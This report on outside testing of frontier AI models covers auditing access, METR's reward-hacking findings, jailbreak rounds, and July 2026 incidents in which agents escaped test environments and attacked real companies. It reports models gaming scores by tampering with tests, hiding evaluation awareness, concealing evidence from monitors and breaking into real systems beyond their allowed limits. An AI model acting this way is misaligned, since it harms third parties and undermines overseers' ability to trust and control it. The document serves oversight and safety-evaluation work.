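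In both cases the tool only supplied a lead, which the agent had to confirm by questioning the model, and it often failed to do so. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the agent, and a more capable auditor might have made better use of the same evidence.

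Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, reached a similar result with models trained to keep a secret. One model had learned the user's gender but denied knowing it. Prefilling the model's answer or the user's reply revealed the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. White-box tools also improved on the baseline in those two settings, but by less. In the third setting, where the secret was a single word, no method worked well when the auditor asked directly.

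In an earlier draft of that study, white-box tools looked much better at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained the models on little except material related to their secrets, which left an unusually clear trace in the models' activations. The advantage disappeared once the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training data. Other experiments with planted behaviours may overstate the usefulness of white-box tools for the same reason.

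These results also show that "black-box" can mean very different kinds of access. An API that accepts only ordinary messages does not let a tester prefill an answer or write part of the user's turn. A developer could offer those options without showing the tester any activations, and in these experiments they helped more than activations did.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a game at Anthropic in which behaviour alone was enough to identify the saboteurs. Three of five Claude models had learned to sabotage the company's work, for instance by disabling a safety monitor they were supposed to repair. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who normally takes part in Anthropic's audits had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly. The agent's own reports and scores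 identified only one of the saboteurs, because the clearest evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts.

The saboteurs had not learned to hide, though, and one mentioned its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. Skilled transcript reading therefore worked on a model that made little effort to hide, but failed on Cedar, whose outputs contained nothing suspicious.

### The case for access to internals

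Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, before these experiments, that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only write prompts learns only how the model responds to the prompts she chooses. With access to the internals, she can also disturb the activations without first finding a prompt that has the same effect. If the model still behaves safely, that is better evidence of its safety than safe responses to a list of prompts.

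They add that many black-box attacks depend on white-box methods. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models came from researchers who used gradients to find a harmful prompt on an open model and then tried the same prompt on the closed one. An auditor with access to the closed model's gradients could search for such prompts on that model directly.

They also argue that auditors should be able to fine-tune the model, because training on a small number of harmful examples can bring back a dangerous ability that safety training has hidden. They want auditors to have the developer's code, documentation and training data too. For example, a fine-tuning set-up can take weeks or months to get right, so it helps to start from the developer's. The later experiments support both points. Training was the most effective method in the UK institute's game, and searching the training data helped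 Anthropic's agents.

The evidence for reading activations is weaker. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, and that human-written prompts are among the most effective. They argue that auditors should still have both kinds of access because white-box methods find different failures. That is plausible, but in the two AuditBench cases above, a black-box tool did at least as well as any white-box tool.

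A newer argument is that black-box audits can mislead if a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* had listed faithfulness to how the system behaves in practice as an advantage of these audits.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives evidence that this happens. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model during tests for covert misbehaviour. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

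Reading the chain of thought may not be enough to detect evaluation awareness. Anthropic looked for it in the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned it in its reasoning at a rate of 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the related activity inside Mythos Preview and another model, Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

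Apollo Research therefore asks for at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, access to activations and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can make a model less aware of being tested, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo carries out such evaluations and would benefit from this access, but its request for equal treatment is reasonable, because a developer that corrects for evaluation awareness in its own tests has little reason to trust an outside test that does not.

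However, the o3 experiment supports a narrower request, because it required control over the model's reasoning text, which a developer could allow without exposing any activations. The case for access to activations rests mostly on Anthropic's work on its own models, where nobody knows for certain when a model has recognised a test. AuditBench also gives a reason for caution. If a model behaves worse after someone alters its activations, it may have stopped putting on good behaviour for the test, or the change may simply have damaged it. A tester would at least need to compare the result with the effects of unrelated changes of similar size.

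### Are the tools good enough?

Sceptics can reply that white-box tools are too immature to justify the security risk of exposing a model's internals, and that skilled testers can usually find what they need through conversation. For now, the experiments mostly support this view when the aim is to discover an unwanted behaviour. The best results came from varied prompts, a flexible interface and someone who followed up on odd answers.

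The reply is less convincing for a model that conceals something well. On the hardest AuditBench models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Black-box methods were not enough there either. In the UK institute's game, the probes gave a correct warning that transcripts and prompts had not. The auditors ignored it because they had no good way to check it, but better validation methods could make such warnings usable. Outside evaluators have also had little chance to develop these methods on the strongest closed models, because developers have rarely given them the access.

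### Which questions need which access

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort testing techniques by how much access to the model's internals they require. Attacking safeguards with prompts requires only black-box access, checking for leaks of training data requires somewhat more, and using gradients to look for a backdoor requires still more. Some questions also require the tester to choose each step as they go.

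| Research question | Live interaction | Access inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a known failure occur on a fixed set of prompts? | Not needed | Not needed |
| Does the developer's test measure what it should? | Not needed, though the reviewer needs documents and answers to questions | Not needed |
| Does the model have a harmful habit that nobody has thought to test for? | Needed, because odd answers have to be followed up | Can supply leads |
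| Does its behaviour change over a long conversation? | Needed, though an automated tester can do much of it | Not needed |
| Can the model do more than its test score suggests? | Not needed if the tester can supply worked examples | Training access needed, but not a view of the activations |
| Does it behave differently when it thinks it is being tested? | Helpful for designing realistic tests | Control over its reasoning text, and activations if it may not mention the test |
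| Does it contain a backdoor with an unknown trigger? | Helpful once there is a suspect | Gradients or other internals needed |

Some of the deeper tests therefore suit a developer-run evaluation. The UK institute's auditors missed Oak because they ran out of time to train it on one worked hacking example. A developer could have run that training for them and sent back the score. In AuditBench, by contrast, the sparse autoencoder's features only suggested asking the model about regulation. An auditor who received a list of those features but could not question the model would still not have known what the model did.

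## Testing through an API before release: METR and the government institutes

Most outside testers access an unreleased model through an API and choose each step of the testing themselves. The developer still decides which version they see, how long they have access to it, and how much to tell them about the model.

METR depends on such arrangements to evaluate closed models. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eleven evaluations from September 2024 to November 2025, eight of them done in partnership with a developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights.

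METR's main measurement is the time horizon. Its staff collect software tasks, work out how long each takes a skilled person, and let the model attempt them as an agent, which means that it can run commands, read the output and try again. They then fit a curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model spends on them.

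OpenAI gave METR more to work with in each of these three tests:

| | o3, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 15 days | Three weeks | Not stated |
| Model access | Early checkpoints | Reasoning traces in some tests | Final version, a version without guardrails, raw chain of thought |
| Information | Some of OpenAI's own test results, with context | Background that METR requested, including written assertions | Incidents inside OpenAI, benchmark scores, answers to a risk questionnaire |
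| Time horizon | 1 hour 30 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | No robust figure |

METR revised its tasks between the 2025 tests and the 2026 one, so the horizons are only roughly comparable.

### o3 and GPT-5

METR had little time to test o3 and used only simple agent scaffolds. It expected that more elicitation effort could produce higher scores, according to remarks quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The 90-minute horizon is therefore better read as a lower limit on what o3 could do.

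o3 also cheated. According to OpenAI's summary of METR's findings, about 1% of all attempts involved reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The rate was much higher on a task that asked o3 to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 runs it successfully tampered with the scoring code, for instance by altering the timer. METR scored successful cheating as zero. It saw nothing in o3's outputs that suggested sandbagging, but outputs might not reveal it, and METR thought reliable detection would probably require the model's internal reasoning.

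With GPT-5, METR could read some of that reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that METR used another model, o4-mini, to search 789 runs for signs of sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. METR's staff also read runs themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. In one run it correctly identified a task as METR's.

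OpenAI also stated in writing that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. METR said this background information gave it much more confidence than it had in earlier pre-release tests.

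METR could not verify these assertions through the API, and some of them cover only what OpenAI knew. They are still useful because OpenAI's researchers might already know of a better elicitation technique that METR would need a long time to find. A specific written statement is also easier to hold a company to than a general assurance that the model is safe.

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically about its abilities or sabotage their work, or to copy itself and operate outside human control. It expected these conclusions to hold after a further improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. That margin mattered because, by the time of the test, the best time to act on a serious risk would already have passed. A model can cause harm before its release, either inside the company or after a theft. METR also warned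 that it had not taken rigorous measures against sandbagging, and that a sufficiently capable model could undermine such tests.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Of the three tests, METR (2026) had the deepest access with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent set-up. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

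| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A simplified example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose 20 tasks each take a person 40 hours, and the model solves 4 honestly, fails 8 and cheats on 8. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 20%, and the horizon is probably well below 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60%, and the horizon is above 40 hours. If METR drops the 8 cheating attempts, the rate is 33%, but it is based on only 12 tasks.

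Each method makes an assumption about how the model would have done if it had not cheated, which METR did not observe. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it could not have solved the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of that confidence interval is more than five years of full-time human work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

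More access to the model would not have solved this problem. Seeing the model's raw reasoning can help a tester recognise cheating, and testing a version without guardrails makes refusals less likely to lower the score, but neither shows how the model would have done on a task where it cheated. METR needs tasks with fewer loopholes, and more tasks long enough to challenge such a model. It also notes that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so it might get a clearer result by revising them and rerunning the test, which requires more time rather than deeper access.

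METR therefore relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress for its overall judgement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks. It did not expect the model to enable fully automated AI research, or to reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This judgement is reasonable, but less independent than one based on a good measurement by METR itself, because the benchmark scores came from the developer.

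METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it had done, because this suggested that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR recognises that the incidents OpenAI caught are weak evidence about any that it missed. Some of the incidents involved attempts to have another instance of the model conceal evidence, and METR says it could become more concerned if a future model appeared to behave much better, because that model might have learned to evade monitoring. Checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

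Other outside tests of GPT-5.6 Sol address the same concern. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that Apollo found stated awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo could not tell whether the model noticed such tests less often or just mentioned them less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model had some control over what appeared in its chain of thought, but saw no evidence that this currently makes monitoring its reasoning invalid, so the chain of thought remains useful evidence for testers who can get it. On maths problems the model had to solve without visible reasoning, its time horizon was 3.6 minutes, up from 2.3 for GPT-5.5.

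As with gpt-oss, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says it understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions as a result. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The same problem will arise whenever a developer shares more internal information, because more of the tester's conclusions will then depend on material the developer can withhold.

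### What the government institutes test

AISI and its US counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave the US institute early access to test hacking and biological capabilities. AISI tested those areas as well as chemical risks, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI's chapter on outside assessments summarises what METR, Apollo and a security firm found, but gives no results from either government institute, so readers can't tell from it whether the institutes found anything that should have affected the release.

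AISI has since explained more about the testing conditions it wants. To measure a model's hacking skills, it switches off the developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had also commonly allowed models to use the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have internet access too.

To test safeguards, by contrast, the tester should attack the same combination of model, filters and monitoring that the public will use, because a small change to any of them could open or close a gap. If the developer changes the safeguards in response to the test, somebody needs to test them again.

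### The GPT-5.5 dispute

That second test was the subject of a dispute over GPT-5.5. AISI judged the model the most capable in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to offer it to the public with safeguards. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards that works for many different prohibited requests.

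OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its external testing campaigns had confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks. But AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration worked. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. He adds that companies have no obligation to listen to the institutes, and that no developer should make the final decision alone.

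Hashim does not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous, and he acknowledges that the new safeguards might have been effective and that OpenAI also monitored requests and banned suspicious accounts. His criticism of the testing is strong, because fixing one jailbreak is poor evidence that the safeguards will stop the next, especially when the first took only six hours to find. But the criticism does not settle who should decide on a release. A developer could address much of it by giving AISI the final configuration and enough time to attack it. A government veto would need a separate argument about who should bear the risk of error.

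### Repeated rounds and short windows

AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and trying again after OpenAI changed its safeguards. OpenAI gave the testers information that a real attacker would not have: the chain of thought of its safety monitor, the exact wording of its policies, and how its filters classified each attempt, shown in real time. Four private organisations had similar access from 3 June 2026 and worked for more than a month. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

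AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific methods AISI reported, but AISI expected more testing to reveal similar ones. The rounds therefore removed known weaknesses but did not show that new ones had become hard to find.

OpenAI's internal testing had the same limit. Its best automated attack solved 83% of a set of hacking tasks without safeguards, 10% with the initial safeguards, and none after further changes. Stopping that attack is an improvement, but a different attack might still work.

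A more informative measure would be the effort needed to find each new jailbreak. If comparable testers needed more time in each round, that would suggest that the safeguards were getting stronger overall. For GPT-5's biology safeguards, 19 specialists worked for about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, or about one every eight hours, according to OpenAI. Only three reports contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon, or roughly one per 127 hours. OpenAI said its monitoring system would also have blocked those three. These figures may understate the effort an outside attacker would need, since a tester who sees how the filters respond can work faster.

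Retesting takes time that many evaluators do not have. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the security nonprofit FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5's safeguards. Even METR's three weeks with GPT-5 were shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

Short testing windows cause the most difficulty when an agent has to work for a long time. In the incidents that Anthropic later investigated, individual runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. A tester who discovers on Wednesday that a task has a loophole would have to fix the task, rerun it and read the results by Friday. Running many copies at once speeds up the test but produces more transcripts to read.

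In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each company ran its own safety tests through the other's API, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic examined models including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it studied from either company except o3. Few independent testers have as much experience with such tests as a rival developer. But these models were already on sale, so the tests could not prevent their release, and competitors may be reluctant to share unreleased models with each other.

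### Tests that reached real systems

When a tester runs an agent through an API, the model runs on the developer's servers, but the agent can act from the tester's computers. In July 2026 several companies learned how much harm an agent could do from there.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw, then entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its hacking-test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

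All four happened in capture-the-flag environments that the security firm Irregular built. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts did not state which systems Claude could attack.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, obtained passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised the company was real but carried on, in some runs because it assumed the company must be part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its own models also broke into a real website after a name in Irregular's environment matched a real one.

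Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used the company's leaked credentials to get further into its systems. An internal Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's later reruns.

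AISI had a separate incident in the same month, in tests where internet access was deliberate. It tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

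These events also made the test results less reliable. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, as well as accounts and files that later agents found and used, so AISI's runs were no longer fully independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI thinks this may have encouraged rule-breaking, although some agents with correct instructions also broke the rules.

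### What the models' reasoning did not settle

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic largely took this to be what the model believed. In September, Anthropic revised that view, and it now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

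The revision came largely from resampling, restarting a model from a chosen point in the transcript after changing the evidence it sees. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 continued much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations and says they gave only weak evidence that some of the model's statements differed from its internal state.

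An outside tester who could read the raw reasoning but couldn't resample might well have accepted Anthropic's first explanation. Like prefilling, resampling needs only an API that lets testers edit and continue a run. Resampling would be a valuable addition to the access METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, especially for deciding whether a model acted on a mistake or used one as an excuse.

Automated monitors can make the same error as a human reader. Anthropic found in tests that new monitors reviewing the chain of thought after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour.

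### Running a model in the tester's own environment

Testers who run agents on their own machines now have to treat containment as part of the test. Irregular's environment seemed low-risk because everything in it was fictional, but the models inside were able to attack whatever else they could reach. The developer may not notice such attacks either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered evaluations, especially outside ones, and that it had mostly reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterwards.

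Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and has resumed them for organisations that commit to a set of practices:

- The test runs without internet access by default, and the environment connects only to the model's API. The tester checks this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds.
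- Before the evaluation, the model tries to escape the environment under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it does not.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and gives limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" remains valid if somebody has misconfigured the network, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
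- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, ends the exercise if the model exceeds its scope and alerts a person.

Anthropic follows the same practices internally. It has also moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger isolation and added a pre-release test in which a misconfigured challenge has no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in a simulation of its own incident, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

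AISI has introduced similar measures. It will build monitoring that can block actions during a run, add checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and require testers to justify internet access in each case. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation, monitoring and incident reporting.

The new practices have drawbacks. Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less like a real attack, so the results may underestimate what a determined human could do with the model. Explicit limits can also hide a problem, because a model that obeys them in a test might still behave recklessly when a customer forgets to state any. It therefore makes sense to measure hacking skill with explicit limits and to study recklessness separately in a simulation where the model cannot reach anyone.

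Small evaluators may struggle to do the extra security work, particularly in a one-week window. Some also ask developers not to keep records of their tests, which OpenAI offered where needed for GPT-5. This can protect a tester's confidential questions, but the developer then has little to review if something goes wrong, so the tester has to keep complete logs and watch the runs as they happen.

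## The double-blind test of Gemini

A tester who uses an API sends her questions to the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to keep them, but she has no way to check. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which testers would rely largely on encryption instead of that promise. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how outside organisations tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their questions. Google could not see the model's answers either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software that coordinated the trial.

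The testers were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026.

### Why evaluators have secrets

Both sides in an evaluation want to withhold something that the other side needs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator requires. P_E and R_M are the same things with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual when both pairs overlap:

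P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The first overlap can include the model's weights, architecture and training data. The second can include the evaluator's questions. A developer has no direct need to read them, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to get that is to watch the queries, which reveal the questions.

Once a developer has the questions, the questions may end up in a later model's training data, deliberately or by accident. The model can then score well without having the general ability the test should measure. This was the worry about FrontierMath, and the ARC Prize Foundation avoided it by testing o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and keeping its fully private set away from developers' APIs. If the questions leak, the evaluator has to write new ones and then can't compare new models with old ones on the same test.

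Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves. Evaluators may even want to hide the scoring method, because a developer that knows they will count only how many harmful prompts a filter catches can make the filter block almost everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test from details such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

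Secrecy can also limit what evaluators find. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could share more access and information instead, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knows. That works well for a fixed set of questions, but less well for tests of a model's full ability, because the developer often knows the best elicitation methods.

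### The trial run with GPT-2

*TRUCE*, a 2024 proposal for private benchmarking, would protect both sides by having either a trusted third party or sealed hardware hold the model and the questions. OpenMined tried the hardware approach later that year with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own models, and the institute supplied five rows of a biology dataset in place of confidential questions.

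Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a commercial developer would normally want to hide, so the trial tested the procedure but did not protect any real secrets.

### How the enclave works

The Gemini trial used the same basic approach with a commercial model and unpublished questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the manufacturer of an enclave's chip burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything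 in the enclave's memory with it, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read the data even if it inspects the memory directly.

The participants also need to know what software the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the layer. The chip signs these fingerprints, and each participant compares them with the expected values before sending anything secret. This process is called hardware attestation, and it is different from the written attestations that developers give evaluators. Each participant includes a new random number when requesting the signed fingerprints, so that nobody can reply with an old set. If the software is open source and anyone can rebuild it exactly, participants can identify the program that matches a fingerprint.

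A double-blind test then follows seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the questions and any code for the test.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to turn the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Both parties request the signed fingerprints and check them.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties can exchange mock versions of the model or questions to develop it. With a standard interface they can skip this step.
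5. Both parties upload their real code and secrets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it. A party can black out lines that contain trade secrets, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines use only functions from an agreed list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both parties have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party they agreed should receive it.

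The Gemini trial ran in Google's cloud on a single Nvidia H100 graphics chip. In the general design, the evaluator receives only summary scores, but in this trial AVERI received the model's encrypted answers. Its staff decrypted and graded them, so they could see how the model had failed as well as how often.

### What the testers asked

| | AVERI | Singapore's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
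| Source of the prompts | Unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons | Its own private set |
| Subject | Weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime | Harmful content in Singapore's context |
| Number of prompts | Not published | Not published |
| Result | Confidential report to Google | Not published |

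MLCommons says the full AILuminate benchmark has over 24,000 prompts, but AVERI used only a selection. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI ran the test in July and August and gave Google a report containing qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers. The participants have not said what the trial cost.

The public therefore knows that the procedure ran, but not how Gemini behaved. A published score would also have needed careful interpretation. MLCommons warns that a good result "does not mean that your model is safe", only that the benchmark did not reveal critical weaknesses. The benchmark normally uses other AI models to grade the answers, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, so a score based on grading by AVERI's staff might not be comparable with other models' scores.

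The choice of model also made this an easy case. Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model of its generation, and it had been generally available since July 2025, so the test came too late to affect its release. Google's willingness to load this model into an enclave is weak evidence that it would do the same with an unreleased flagship.

Most information about the trial comes from the organisations that took part. Half of the 30 people who wrote the technical report have a Google affiliation, and Google was an early funder of PySyft. AVERI took no payment for the work, according to MINT Research, though it accepts API credits from Google DeepMind and other developers. The technical report does describe several weaknesses in the set-up, which matter more than these ties for judging how well the trial protected the questions.

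### What AVERI had to take on trust

An enclave protects its users from the company that owns the computer. In this trial, Google owned both the computer and the model AVERI was testing. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI relied partly on Google to confirm that the computer was running the right software.

AVERI also could not inspect all of that software. The plan was to run the model entirely on open-source components, apart from blacked-out lines of code that could call only approved functions. Trask and colleagues found that doing this for Gemini would take too much engineering work, so the software still included some proprietary code that nobody outside Google could check. AVERI knew and accepted this. The operating system's source code was open, but outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy because each build included private signing keys.

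These gaps weaken the claim that Google "cannot see" the prompts. The unchecked code could have copied them even with the memory encryption working and the attestation valid, since attestation shows which software is running, not whether it is harmless. The arrangement was still much safer than an API, which gives the developer every question by default. Here, someone at Google would have had to build in a leak or overlook one. Accidental logging, probably the more common danger, also became much less likely.

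The hardware is another possible weak point. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that researchers broke earlier secure chips by disturbing their operation or by using side channels (indirect clues such as timing). *SparSEEty* (2026) describes a side-channel method for extracting tokens from some systems that serve language models. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), it is unclear how well current enclaves would withstand a determined attack, and secure evaluations might need new chips. Physical access makes many attacks easier, and in the Gemini trial the machine was in Google's data centre. A data centre that belongs to neither side would make sense for a highly sensitive government test.

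Google also gave up some control, because it could not see what the testers asked. That hardly matters for a small public model, but the secrecy would make it easier for a dishonest evaluator to misuse a stronger, helpful-only model. To address this risk, both sides could approve a monitor that runs inside the enclave and stops suspicious sessions without showing the developer the prompts. The trial did not test such a monitor.

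### What it costs

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of an enclave below 5%, but they took this figure from Nvidia and did not measure it in the trial. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report 5–7% for ordinary use of a model. Both work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave services. Their results include GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics chips, so the approach is not limited to small models.

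Larger models will need many connected machines. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about the model. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support this kind of protection in October 2025. A developer that normally runs a model on unsupported chips has to adapt it before the test, and someone should then check that the adapted version behaves the same way.

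For now, people's time limits these tests more than computing does. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review. The parties can give their approvals at different times, but the enclave has to stay switched on until it has both, because its memory keys disappear when it stops. Someone has to pay for the graphics chip while it sits idle. A joint call is often simpler, though the time difference makes it awkward for testers in Singapore and engineers in California.

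### Changing course between runs

AVERI could read the model's answers, so the method would allow it to write new prompts in response and request another run. A second approval should be quick if only the prompts change, because both sides have already reviewed the code. Replacing single questions with long conversations would require new code and a new review.

How much this slows her down depends on how she groups her prompts. In the earlier example, the failure needs three unusual features, each present in one prompt out of 50, and a tester with live access can find it in about 150 prompts. If every prompt required a 28-minute approval, as in the 2024 trial, her search would take 70 hours.

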